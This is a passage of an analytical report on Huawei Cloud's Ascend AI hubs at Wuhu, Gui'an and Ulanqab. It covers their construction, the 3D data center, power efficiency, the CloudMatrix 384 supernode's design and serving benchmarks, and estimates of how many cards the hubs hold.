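# Huawei Cloud's Wuhu data center and its Ascend AI clusters in Wuhu, Gui'an and Ulanqab

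## The three hubs and the Wuhu site

Huawei Cloud is the cloud-computing arm of Huawei Technologies, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company. It rents out AI computing capacity based on Ascend, Huawei's own family of AI chips. The capacity is mainly in three places, which Huawei calls its core hubs: Gui'an in the south-western province of Guizhou, Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, and Wuhu in Anhui, on the Yangtze some 300 km west of Shanghai. Wuhu, the newest, opened on 14 June 2024. Most public figures about the hubs come from Huawei, often from speeches at launch events. Many describe what a design could support, which may be far more than is installed.

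Huawei counts its AI capacity in cards, each of which is one packaged Ascend processor. In the 910C generation each package holds two pieces of silicon (dies), so a count of dies is twice the count of cards. A cluster is a large number of servers networked to work on shared jobs, such as training one big model. Vendors usually state a cluster's speed in petaflops, where one petaflops is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. The figure means little without the number format, because a chip typically performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones such as BF16. The basic measure for the building is IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment draws. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the site's total electricity divided by its IT power. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that no electricity went to cooling, lighting or electrical losses.

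### What Huawei Cloud rents out, and why anyone would rent it

The basic product is access to Ascend processors over a network. When the service went on sale in September 2023, it included ready-to-use models, such as the open-source LLaMA and GLM, and more than 30 tools for preparing data and adapting models, according to Huawei Cloud's *Reshaping Industries with AI* (2023). Much AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, so customers who move to Ascend have to adapt it. In a second release a day later, Huawei Cloud (2023) offered tools to convert this software. It also offered support for the common frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow and for 90% of the "operators", the elementary functions programmers use to build a model.

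Since September 2025 a customer can also skip the processors. Under the AI Token Service, which runs on Huawei's 384-card CloudMatrix 384 system, the customer sends a request to a model and receives only the finished output, as Huawei Cloud (2025) described it. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.)

Huawei's case for renting AI computing starts with the power and cooling a building must provide. In 2023 the company said that a server cabinet doing AI work used six to eight times as much energy as an ordinary one, and that training a large model could take hundreds to tens of thousands of processors. By 2025 it was telling customers that cabinets would have to go from 10 kW to 70 kW, and possibly to 200 kW, which ordinary air-cooled rooms cannot handle. A Huawei Cloud customer would need only a pair of optical fibers to connect.

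Another risk is building for the wrong chip. Zhou Yuefeng, Huawei Cloud's chief executive, told reporters in September 2026 that AI chips now change almost every year, so a new data center can be out of date on the day it is finished. Li 李 (2026) put the usual time from groundbreaking to use at 18 to 24 months in *华为部署全球首个3D数据中心*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai. The 2023 sales pitch also promised computing without worry about "supply continuity", a relevant concern in a country where export restrictions block access to Nvidia's advanced processors.

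All of this comes from the seller, but the argument about obsolescence is sound, if limited, because a company that rents is not left owning an outdated building. Figures on idle capacity also favor renting. Guo Nan, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said at the same event that Chinese data centers fill about 58% of their racks on average, and some AI centers less than 30%. A company that builds for itself may well end up with empty racks. But the figures also mean that Huawei has competitors with space to fill, so they support renting in general more than renting Ascend.

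### Opening dates and construction

Gui'an has the earliest recorded date of the three hubs. Huawei opened its data center there in December 2021, with a design PUE of 1.12, according to China Daily's *Huawei opens data center in Southwest China's Guizhou*. Zhang Ping'an, then chief executive of Huawei Cloud, launched the AI service at a developer conference in Dongguan on 7 July 2023, according to PR Newswire's *HDC.Cloud 2023 was Held* (2023). The service went on general sale on 21 September 2023.

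On that September day Huawei stated that it "has built three AI compute centers in Gui'an, Ulanqab, and Wuhu". Wuhu formally opened nine months later. Some AI equipment may already have been running there, or Huawei may have announced the center as built before construction was finished. Either way, "built" in a Huawei release is weak evidence that a site was open to customers.

Zhang announced the start of operations at Wuhu on 14 June 2024 and said the site completed the company's national network of hubs. Sina Technology reported from the opening that Huawei planned 3 million servers for the site. That figure is for the full build-out and includes servers of every kind, most of which may not contain an AI chip.

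Construction has continued at more than one hub since then. Huawei's cloud subsidiary proposed a 220-kilovolt substation for the first phase of AZ3, a further site at Gui'an, and the proposal went through environmental review in March 2025, according to the Guizhou hydropower design institute's *贵安华为云数据中心 AZ3 马场区域一期项目* (2025). Few single customers need that voltage, which is used in transmission grids. In Wuhu, work on a new type of building, the "3D data center", began in June 2025, and Huawei presented the result at an industry conference there on 15 September 2026.

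The announcement, reproduced in 中国日报网's *首个3D数据中心，携手产业共建AIDC新范式* (2026), lists Gui'an, Wuhu and Horinger as the three core hubs and says Huawei is building 3D data centers at all of them. Horinger is near Hohhot and, like Ulanqab, is in Inner Mongolia. It replaces Ulanqab in the list, but this does not show that Huawei has left Ulanqab.

### Eastern data, western computing

The choice of sites follows a national policy. China's eastern cities produce most of the demand for computing, while land and power are easier to find in the west. The "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan, first proposed in 2020, set out to send data from the east to data centers in the west. According to Asia Financial, the plan has eight "computing hubs" containing ten "data centre clusters". Huawei uses confusingly similar terms, but in the plan a hub is a region and a cluster is a district full of data centers,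 often with many owners.

Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer cool air, empty land and a lot of renewable electricity. The government wants data centers to get 80% of their power from renewable sources by the end of the decade, according to *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. Simeng Deng, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, told AFP that server farms can also use surplus wind and solar power. The showpiece is Gui'an, where Huawei built its largest data center to resemble a European town, with a clock tower. It is less clear how much Guizhou benefits. The province's economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country.

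A western site's distance from Shanghai adds network delay. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km of fiber, so a signal from Shanghai to Gui'an and back, roughly 3,000 km in all, needs at least 15 milliseconds before any equipment adds delay. Huawei says the network delay from Wuhu is about 5 milliseconds to Shanghai and Hangzhou and under 2 to Nanjing. The difference matters for online games and for payment systems that exchange many messages in a row. It matters less for a chatbot, which may take seconds to write an answer, and hardly at all for training a model over several weeks.

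According to Huanqiu 环球网's *华为云华东(芜湖)数据中心正式开服,助力构建全国“算力一张网”* (2024), Zhang nonetheless gave Wuhu a wide range of work: companies' live online services, data analysis together with AI training and inference (running a finished model for users), and disaster backups. The division of labor between east and west is therefore loose, since Wuhu can take work that needs a fast response but Huawei also sells it for work that can tolerate delay.

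Many of the server farms built in western China stood idle while demand stayed near the coast, according to TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country*. In response, Beijing wants to connect the scattered sites and sell their spare capacity. In June 2026, The Next Web (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years and join the country's facilities into a single grid by 2028. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of it, and domestic suppliers, including Huawei, would provide at least 80% of the core technology. However, Semafor's *China’s $300 billion plan to build more data centers* (2026) cites a China technology expert's warning of a growing mismatch between supply and demand, with hundreds of projects reportedly canceled.

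### The data island and its subsidies

Wuhu became known abroad through a Financial Times report on a project that one supplier called "the Stargate of China", after the $500 billion American data center project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The project centers on a 760-acre island of former rice fields, which planners are turning into a "data island" for Huawei and the three state carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. It is meant to serve the nearby cities of Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing.

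Press accounts attach $37 billion to the project. OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower*, a summary of the Financial Times report, gives this figure as the total investment of 15 companies with data centers in Wuhu, so it is not Huawei's own spending.

TechRadar also reported subsidies of up to 30% of the cost of AI chips. These would suit the carriers, which buy their chips, better than Huawei, which designs its own. Huawei would benefit even without receiving a subsidy, because carriers that cannot get Nvidia's best processors have to choose among domestic suppliers.

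Data Center Map lists two Huawei data centers in Wuhu, *Huawei Wuhu-Jiangbei* on Chujiang Avenue in Jiujiang District and *Huawei Wuhu-Sanshan* on West Eshan Road, 12.91 km away. Huanqiu's report describes three campuses joined by fiber, so "the Wuhu data center" in the June 2024 opening announcement is Huawei's name for the whole group. The two listed sites may be two of these campuses.

The land area supports this reading. Sina Technology's English text gives the planned site's area as about 6,000 acres, which is almost certainly a mistranslation of 6,000 *mu*, a Chinese unit of about a sixth of an acre. The site would then cover roughly 990 acres, more than the whole island that Huawei shares with three other companies.

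It is less clear which campus holds the 3D building. The building backs on to the Yangtze, but both districts border the river. World Construction Network says work on a "Wuhu Sanshan Data Center Phase One" began in the second quarter of 2023, two years too early for the 3D building, and only the district's name links that project to Huawei.

### From the grid to the river

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a data center has to remove about as much energy as it takes in. Fans can cool a 10 kW cabinet, but at 80 kW the airflow needed becomes impractical. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for each degree of warming, so operators of dense AI equipment pipe liquid to the processors instead.

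Huawei said in September 2025 that its fully liquid-cooled centers in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and Anhui could remove up to 80 kW of heat per cabinet. Cabinets may run well below that limit. At 80 kW each, 1,250 cabinets would hold 100 MW of IT load, compared with 10,000 cabinets in a conventional room at 10 kW each.

The 3D data center rearranges the building around this density. A conventional data center puts cabinets, electrical gear and cooling machinery side by side on one level. Huawei stacked them, borrowing from chip factories the idea of separating the production floor from the floors that supply it. *探秘3D数据中心* (Wu 吴, 2026), a report carried by the state news agency Xinhua, describes the Wuhu building from the bottom up. The ground floor holds the cooling plant, which can draw on the Yangtze for cold water. The second floor holds only the computing equipment, with the network switches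 in the middle to keep the cables short. The third floor holds the power cabinets. The roof is the fourth layer, used for backup, and holds batteries and cooling towers. Diesel generators stand at the edge of the campus.

Electricity reaches the cabinets from above and coolant from below. Reporters from the technology outlet Zhidx 智东西 visited the day before the launch. According to their article, *华为发全球首个3D数据中心！预制化率超90%，机电交付缩至3个月* (2026), the run from power module to cabinet can shrink from 17 meters to 5, and the supply available for computing can rise from 76 MW to 168 MW. With the same cable and current, the shorter run would cut losses on that stretch by about 70%, but it is only one of several stretches between the grid and the chip. The 168 MW is a design maximum. For scale, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the IT power of Huawei's entire Horinger campus at 170 MW.

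Separate floors also let the operator run each at its own temperature. The chips produce most of the heat and have their own liquid circuit, so the operator doesn't have to chill the electrical rooms to suit them. Power and cooling reach the cabinets in self-contained blocks, or PODs, which should keep a fault in one from spreading to the others. The lithium batteries, which are the most likely thing in the building to catch fire, sit in explosion-proof compartments on the roof. When a new generation of chips arrives, Huawei expects to replace the equipment on the second floor and leave the rest alone. Zhidx found Ascend 950 equipment there in September 2026, but the building has not yet gone through a replacement.

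Huawei told Yicai Global that the design takes nine months to build, compared with 18 to 24 for a traditional one (*China's Huawei Debuts World's First 3D Data Center Architecture*, 2026). To save time, factories assemble and test more than 90% of the mechanical and electrical systems as prefabricated modules. Crews on site mainly connect the modules, a stage that Huawei says takes three months instead of six. A steel frame lets the crews work on several floors at once.

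Accounts of the construction dates differ. Ren Shulu, a Huawei senior vice-president, said that work began in June 2025 and ended in March 2026, about nine months later. Zhidx reports that it started on 30 June 2025 and ended with delivery a year later, at the end of June 2026. It describes nine months as the standard schedule that Huawei drew from the project: five for the structure, three for the machinery and one for testing and handover. Building work may have ended in March, with the handover to the operator in June.

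The comparison is just as imprecise. Ren said a conventional build takes about one year, so finishing in nine months saves a quarter of the time. It saves half or more only if a conventional build takes 18 to 24 months. The gain from prefabrication is plausible, but a figure for the whole project requires the same start and end points for both kinds of building, and Huawei's spokesmen have used different ones.

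### How much power goes to overhead

Huawei has claimed a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.1 since the day Wuhu opened, when Zhang gave it as the annual average for liquid-cooled rooms in eastern China. Wuhu did not yet have a year of official operation to average, so for that site the figure was at best a forecast. The company repeated 1.1 in September 2025 for its liquid-cooled centers in all three provinces. GMT8 Press' *Hu Yuhai, President of Huawei Cloud, stated that in the future, data* (2026), an April report on remarks by the president of Huawei's public cloud business, gave an annual average of 1.15 for the three locations.

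Even a gap this small matters at a large site. The table shows its effect at 100 MW of IT power and includes the national limits that Guo cited.

| PUE | What the figure is | Overhead at 100 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | Company claim for liquid-cooled centers, 2024 and 2025 | 10 MW |
| 1.12 | Design value for Gui'an | 12 MW |
| 1.15 | Company figure, annual average at the three locations, 2026 | 15 MW |
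| 1.25 | National limit for sites in the policy's hub regions | 25 MW |
| 1.30 | National limit for new large data centers | 30 MW |

Increasing the PUE from 1.10 to 1.15 raises the overhead by half, from 10 MW to 15 MW, which adds about 44 million kilowatt-hours over a year. The site's total power draw rises by less than 5%, from 110 MW to 115 MW. Both PUE values are well within the national limits.

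The 1.1 figure could describe the best rooms or a cool season, while an annual average includes the humid summers of the lower Yangtze. Nothing suggests that the buildings became less efficient between the two statements. The 1.15 figure is safer for estimating the hubs' electricity use, though it also comes from Huawei.

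## The CloudMatrix 384 system and how it forms clusters

Huawei Cloud has been installing the CloudMatrix 384 system at its hubs since April 2025. The system is a supernode, a group of cards with links so fast that software can treat them as one machine. Each system contains 384 Ascend 910C cards and 192 Kunpeng processors, Huawei's general-purpose chips.

### From card to cluster

Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed description of the CloudMatrix 384 in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. Most of them work for Huawei, which makes the system, and the rest work for SiliconFlow, which runs AI models on it.

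| Level | What it contains | Ascend cards |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Two dies and eight stacks of memory | 1 |
| Server | 8 cards, 4 Kunpeng processors and 7 switch chips | 8 |
| Computing rack | 4 servers | 32 |
| Supernode | 12 computing racks and 4 networking racks | 384 |
| Cluster | Many supernodes | No fixed number |

Each die has 24 cores for multiplying matrices, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model, and 48 cores for simpler operations. The networking racks hold only the switches that connect the servers.

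Huang Jin, a Huawei Cloud vice-president, put the system's peak at 300 petaflops in a May 2025 speech, which 张 reported for Huanqiu. Outside analysts give the same figure and state that it is for BF16, a 16-bit number format. That is about 780 teraflops for each of the 384 cards (a teraflops is a thousandth of a petaflops). The true figure may be slightly lower, because the efficiency results that Zuo and colleagues published imply a peak of about 1,500 teraflops per card on 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit rate is usually half the 8-bit rate, which would put the whole system at about 290 petaflops.

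To build a cluster, Huawei connects supernodes through a separate network that uses RDMA, a standard method for one machine to read or write another's memory without involving its main processor. This network is slower than the links inside a supernode, so engineers try to divide a training job so that the heaviest traffic stays inside. For example, each supernode might work on its own share of the training data and exchange only the results. Huawei's much-quoted cluster of 160,000 cards is a design maximum for 432 supernodes joined this way. A third network connects the servers to storage and to customers.

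### Why link so many chips

Huawei's 910C chip is about a third as fast as Blackwell, the chip in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. American export controls stop Huawei from ordering openly from the most advanced foreign chip factories, so it compensates by using more chips.

The supernode's fast network lets a large model use more of the 384 cards' total peak computing power, which would be the same if the cards sat in separate buildings. A model too big for one card has to run on many, which spend part of their time waiting for data from each other. According to Huang, the computing power of a single card grew 40-fold in eight years, while bandwidth grew only 9-fold inside a server and 4-fold between servers. Faster cards on such a network would mostly spend more time waiting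 for data.

### The Unified Bus

According to Zuo and colleagues, data in a conventional cluster moves at about 256 gigabytes per second inside a server and about 25 between servers. Programmers therefore try to keep closely related work within one server, usually on eight chips. CloudMatrix 384 nearly eliminates this difference in speed with a network called the Unified Bus. Huawei puts the network's bandwidth at 350 gigabytes (2.8 terabits) per second per card. Moving data between servers rather than within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a millionth of a second of delay.

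The bus puts all the memory in the supernode, including the memory attached to the Kunpeng processors, in a single address space. When a card needs data from another server, its request goes to one of the seven switch chips on its board. That chip passes the request to a switch in the networking racks, which forwards it to the board that holds the data. No general-purpose processor has to handle the request on the way. The connections from each server to the networking racks can carry as much traffic as the server's cards can produce, so the racks do not become a bottleneck.

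The supernode has 384 cards because each switch chip in the networking racks has 48 ports, one for each server, and each server holds eight cards. A larger supernode would need switch chips with more ports or another layer of switches.

At these speeds copper cables work only over a few meters, and the system is 16 racks wide. Huawei therefore used optical fiber, with a transceiver at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues counted 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per card. Nvidia announced a 256-chip optical system in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable with so many transceivers. Huawei accepted the same risks because it had less choice of chips.

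### What it costs in power

Huawei has not published the system's power draw. A commonly quoted outside estimate is about 559 kW, or 1.46 kW per card, including its share of the processors, switches and optics. China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* (2026), a newsletter article, estimates 350–500 kW. Even 559 kW would average only 35 kW per rack, less than half of what Huawei says its liquid-cooled rooms can handle.

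The comparison with Nvidia's 72-chip system, in Patel and colleagues' estimates, looks like this:

| Measure | CloudMatrix 384 relative to GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | 5.3 times |
| Peak speed in BF16 | About 1.7 times |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times |
| Power draw | 4.1 times |
| Power per unit of computing | 2.5 times |

If the 559 kW figure is right, the Nvidia system draws about 136 kW, and enough Nvidia systems to reach 300 petaflops would draw about 227 kW. Over a year of continuous running, the Huawei system would use 2.9 million kilowatt-hours more than those Nvidia systems. At an assumed 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost $290,000, which is modest compared with the price of up to $8.2 million per system that World Energy reports.

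Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips rather than power, having added generating capacity equal to that of the whole American grid since 2011. That is a good answer to the complaint about electricity. CloudMatrix 384 makes good use of the scarce chips Huawei can get, but it uses more than five of them for each one in Nvidia's system.

### One request, step by step

Zuo and colleagues tested the system on DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It has a "mixture of experts" design, in which most layers contain 256 specialized sub-networks. A router picks eight of them for each token, so the model uses only about 37 billion parameters per token.

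When a user sends a long document and a question about it, the software first checks whether it has already processed a prompt with the same beginning, as often happens in a long conversation. If so, it fetches the saved intermediate results, called the KV cache, from a caching pool in the memory of the Kunpeng processors.

A group of 16 cards then processes the remaining prompt tokens all at once and produces the first token of the answer. This stage, called prefill, is limited mainly by how fast the cards can do arithmetic. The cards save the new intermediate results and send them over the RDMA network to a different pool, which generates the rest of the answer.

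Decoding, the stage that writes the output, goes one step at a time and depends more on memory speed. It uses 160 cards with two dies each, which gives 320 dies for experts. The 256 specialized experts get one die each. Another 32 dies hold copies of a shared expert that every token uses, and the last 32 hold extra copies of specialized experts to take load off the busy ones.

At each of these layers, the die handling the user's request compresses the token's data to 8-bit numbers and writes it directly into the memory of the dies with the chosen experts. Those dies do their calculations and send back the results, which the original die combines before moving to the next layer. With 256 dies, sending the data took 152 microseconds and returning the results took 149. DeepSeek's software on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, took 194 microseconds to send and 360 to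 return.

Because the pools are separate, the operator can assign more cards to reading when users submit long documents and need short answers, and more to writing when they ask short questions that need long answers.

### How fast it ran

The test used 256 of the 384 cards in one supernode, 160 for decoding and 96 (six groups of 16) for prefill. The model ran in INT8, an 8-bit integer format, because the 910C has no hardware for FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek uses. On 16 benchmarks the converted model scored about the same as DeepSeek's official service.

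For prompts of about 4,000 tokens, Zuo and colleagues compared the speed per card with published results for Nvidia chips:

| System | Prefill, tokens per second | Decoding, tokens per second | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 | 1,943 | 49.4 ms |
| H100 with SGLang, an open-source serving program | 6,288 | 2,172 | About 55.6 ms |
| H800, DeepSeek's production average | 4,026 | 1,850 | About 50 ms |
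| H800, DeepSeek's detailed test | 7,839 | 2,325 | About 50.2 ms |

The decoding figure of 1,943 tokens per second is one card's total across 96 simultaneous requests. Each request receives a token every 49.4 milliseconds, or about 20 per second. To cut that interval to 15 milliseconds, the operator has to reduce the batch to eight requests, which lowers the card's throughput to 538 tokens per second. Throughput is also higher with shorter prompts, which probably explains why Huawei has advertised other speeds. Huawei Cloud (2025) claimed 2,300 tokens per second in June, and the test reached 2,360 with prompts half as long.

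The paper's summary gives a higher prefill speed, 6,688 tokens per second, but this is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load across the experts. The decoding result assumes that the model correctly predicts one extra token in 70% of steps, a rate that could be higher or lower on real text.

Huawei's claim to beat Nvidia depends on dividing tokens per second by the chip's peak speed. By that measure, CloudMatrix 384 scored 1.29 in decoding, against 1.10 for the H100 and at most 1.17 for the H800. This is decent evidence that the network keeps the chips busy, but not that the system is cheaper or uses less electricity per token. The 910C processed fewer tokens per second than the H100 in both prefill and decoding. The Nvidia figures came from separate tests by other teams, some with larger batches, and the comparison left out the GB200 NVL72.

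An experiment with the cache gives stronger evidence of the Unified Bus's value, because only the network changed. Fetching saved results over the bus made prefill up to 1.52 times as fast as fetching them over the ordinary data center network. When the software could reuse 90% of a prompt, the wait for the first token was 59% shorter than with no cache.

### Where the system went first

Zhang Ping'an launched CloudMatrix 384 on 10 April 2025 at a Huawei Cloud conference in Wuhu. 张 (2025), who covered the event for Huanqiu, reported that the system was already running at scale in the Wuhu data center. DIGITIMES's *Huawei debuts 'nuclear-grade' AI supernode, but power-hungry design puts cooling to test* described large-scale deployment there as still under way. Both accounts are probably based on Huawei's announcement, so they don't confirm each other.

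Deng and Sun (2025), in *HUAWEI CLOUD technology may end computing power anxiety*, quote a Huawei vice-president as promising "tens of thousands" of supernodes in the first half of the year. The English text is a rough translation and must mean cards, since even 10,000 supernodes would need 3.84 million cards. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had enough dies from its main foreign supplier for only about 1 million 910C cards across 2024 and 2025.

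On 16 May Huang said that supernode clusters were running at scale in Wuhu, Gui'an and Inner Mongolia, and named Ulanqab as the Inner Mongolian hub. On 20 June Huawei declared the cloud service based on the system fully available.

China Research Collective says instead that Ulanqab received the first system. Its June 2026 article, published more than a year after the launch, contains errors that make it hard to rely on. China Research Collective attributes the throughput that Zuo and colleagues measured with DeepSeek-R1 to a much later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also says that a team gave V4 Pro further training on the single 384-card supernode at Ulanqab. But James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, cites the Shenzhen government as saying that the team used a cluster of 1,000 chips, which would fill more than two supernodes.

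The evidence therefore best supports Wuhu as the first site, with all three hubs equipped by mid-May 2025. Huawei may have tested an early system at Ulanqab before the launch. "At scale" also has no agreed meaning, and the announcements did not include the number of supernodes at each hub.

### Bigger supernodes and the Ascend 950 service

In September 2025 Huawei announced a much larger successor. Huawei Cloud's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* (2025) said that the CloudMatrix supernode would grow from 384 cards to 8,192. 张's *华为全联接大会:昇腾芯片路线图公布,灵衢2.0技术规范开放* (2025) reported that the corresponding hardware, the Atlas 950, was to reach 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops). That figure is for 8-bit numbers, so it is not directly comparable with CloudMatrix 384's 300 petaflops in BF16.

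Larger supernodes can make sense even for customers with smaller jobs. In a simulation based on real workloads, Zuo and colleagues found that a 384-card supernode could keep over 94% of its cards assigned to jobs, compared with less than 91% for one with 224 cards. A larger pool leaves fewer cards unused in groups too small for any waiting job.

The cloud service that Huawei launched a year later uses a smaller cluster than the announced supernode. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) describes 1,024 cards on the Unified Bus, an eighth of the supernode's 8,192. Huawei states a peak of 1 exaflops in FP8, or 2 exaflops in the coarser 4-bit format FP4, and 256 terabytes of shared memory. That is 250 gigabytes per card, but Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists at most 144 gigabytes on an Ascend 950 card, so the total probably includes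 memory attached to other processors.

Huawei has also reduced the size of its planned next-generation system. In 2025 it announced an Ascend 960 supernode with 15,488 cards, but the version it presented in September 2026 has 4,096, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). This version uses a new type of optical unit, which Huawei says saves more than 550 kW by replacing 40,000 conventional transceivers. That saving suggests that optics use a lot of power in systems this large.

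The Ascend 950 is a modest improvement over the 910C per card. It performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, fewer than the roughly 1,500 trillion implied for the 910C, although the 950 figure is for floating-point operations and the 910C figure is for integer operations. The improvements are in the hardware for FP8 and FP4 and in faster links between cards. Huawei claims a 20% gain in token throughput over its previous generation, which is plausible given these changes.

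The service went on sale in China on 30 September 2026 and abroad on 30 November. Customers abroad may not be using the three hubs. In November Huawei and several partners opened a 1 billion yuan ($150 million) cluster for foreign customers in a southern coastal city, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Wuhu had Ascend 950 equipment by September, but that does not show which customers each site serves.

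Huawei's main promises for the service are about reliability. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that a five-level recovery system should sustain training for 40 days and restore work within 10 minutes of a failure. The cards in a training job advance together, so one broken card can stop all of them. The operator then has to find the fault, replace the card and restart from the last saved copy of the model.

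The 40-day claim could mean that the job ran without interruption, or it could allow for repairs. Under the first reading, a 1,024-card cluster would have to run for the equivalent of 112 card-years without a fault that stops the job. The second is much easier to meet. Even with one failure a day and 10 minutes lost each time, the cluster would lose only 0.7% of the 40 days, plus any work done since the last saved copy. The mention of a recovery system makes the second reading more likely.

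The 10-minute target also predates the Ascend 950. Huang described it in May 2025 as part of a "1-3-10" standard, which allows one minute to notice a fault, three to locate it and ten to recover.

Nobody outside Huawei appears to have published a test of either claim. By early December 2026 the Chinese service had been on sale for just over two months, which is long enough for one 40-day run. The overseas service had been on sale for less than a week. The closest thing to a test is the DeepSeek training that James reported, which China Research Collective says completed more than 1,500 steps without interruption. But that job ran on the older 910C, and Huawei was part of the team.

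## How many cards the hubs hold

Huawei does not appear to have published the number of Ascend cards at Gui'an, Ulanqab or Wuhu. It has announced planned server numbers, the largest clusters its designs allow and, more recently, a total for all the supernodes it has deployed. The best figures for a single site come from outside the company. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the number of cards at Huawei's Horinger campus, which is more than 100 km from Ulanqab. They also made a rough comparison with Wuhu.

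### What Huawei has announced

When Huawei launched the Ascend cloud service in July 2023, Zhang Ping'an said that one cluster could supply 2,000 petaflops (IT-Online, 2023). If that figure is for 16-bit numbers, seven CloudMatrix 384 systems would now exceed it. A month later, Chen and Yang (2023) reported in *Development of digital economy accelerating as data cluster grows* that Huawei Cloud planned to put 1 million servers at Gui'an. The table compares these figures with the later ones.

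| Date | Figure | Who stated it | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 2,000 petaflops from one cluster | Zhang Ping'an | Company claim, no hub named |
| August 2023 | 1 million servers at Gui'an | Huawei, through China Daily | Planned, servers of every kind |
| June 2024 | 3 million servers at Wuhu | Huawei, through Sina Technology | Planned, servers of every kind |
| April 2025 | CloudMatrix 384 running "at scale" in Wuhu | Huawei | Company claim of installed systems, no number |
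| 2025 | "Tens of thousands" of supernodes (probably cards) by mid-year | A Huawei vice-president | Promise |
| June 2025 | Up to 160,000 cards in one cluster | Zhang Ping'an | Design maximum |
| August 2025 | Total computing power up 250% in a year | Zhang Ping'an | Company claim, no starting figure |
| September 2025 | 500,000 to 1 million cards in one cluster | Huawei Cloud | Design maximum |
| September 2026 | More than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes | Huawei | Company claim of deployed systems, all sites |
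| September 2026 | 1,024 cards in an Ascend 950 cluster | Zhou Yuefeng | Size of the product on sale |
| November 2026 | Wuhu about equal to Horinger or slightly larger | Cottier and Bye | Outside estimate |

More than 1,000 of Huawei's supernodes have been deployed, TechNode reported from the company's annual conference. This is the most useful company figure because it counts deployed machines. If every supernode is full, together they hold at least 384,000 cards. Huawei did not break the total down by hub, and the total probably includes supernodes in other companies' buildings.

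The number of servers planned is a poor guide to how many are running. According to local figures, about 162,000 racks had power in the summer of 2025 in the Gui'an district, where Apple and Tencent also have data centers, compared with the 1.45 million that developers had planned.

### The 160,000-card cluster

The best-known number comes from Huawei's developer conference on 20 June 2025, where Huawei Cloud stated that 432 supernodes "can be cascaded" into a cluster with "up to 160,000 cards". At 384 cards each, 432 supernodes would hold 165,888, so Huawei rounded down. Huanqiu's *华为云基于CloudMatrix384的昇腾AI云服务全面上线* (2025) has the same two qualifiers in Chinese, *hai neng* ("can also") and *zuigao* ("at most"). Zhang was describing what the architecture would allow for training models with trillions of parameters, and did not claim that Huawei had built such a cluster.

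Two months later, Gizmochina's *Huawei Cloud reports 250% growth in AI computing power* (2025) omitted the qualifiers. Its account of a speech by Zhang in Guiyang described a 160,000-card cluster of 432 supernodes that had run for more than two years without major incidents. The cluster cannot have run that long, because Huawei launched the CloudMatrix 384 supernode in April 2025. The Ascend cloud service was just over two years old at the time of the speech, so someone probably combined the service's reliability record with the supernode's design maximum.

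Gizmochina's article places the CloudMatrix 384 at Gui'an. At 300 petaflops each, 432 supernodes there would supply about 130 exaflops of 16-bit computing, but local figures from that summer put the whole Gui'an district's capacity, across all owners, at just over 90 exaflops.

The cluster's 432 supernodes would together draw about 241 MW at the outside estimate of 559 kW each, or 278 MW with cooling and other overhead at Huawei's stated PUE of 1.15. The 3D building in Wuhu can supply at most 168 MW to its computers, so the cluster would need at least two such buildings. A large campus could accommodate this, but Huawei has not announced a cluster spanning several buildings at any of the three hubs.

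In September 2025 Huawei Cloud raised the maximum, saying that its planned 8,192-card supernodes could support clusters of 500,000 to 1 million cards. The upper figure exceeds the 800,000 Ascend chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made that year.

In an unrelated project, DeepSeek reportedly plans to install the same round number of Ascend chips, 160,000, at its own site in Inner Mongolia, not in a Huawei hub. The chips would be the newer 950DT model and form part of what the German technology site Hardwareluxx describes as a gigawatt-scale cluster.

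### Estimating chips from cooling equipment

The cooling equipment on a building shows roughly how much computing the building can hold. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images of Horinger and identified the type, size and number of the cooling units. They used these to estimate how much heat each building could remove, and so how much IT power it could support.

Horinger has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern buildings have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye excluded them as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the western and southern zones have dense cooling equipment and could together support 286 MW.

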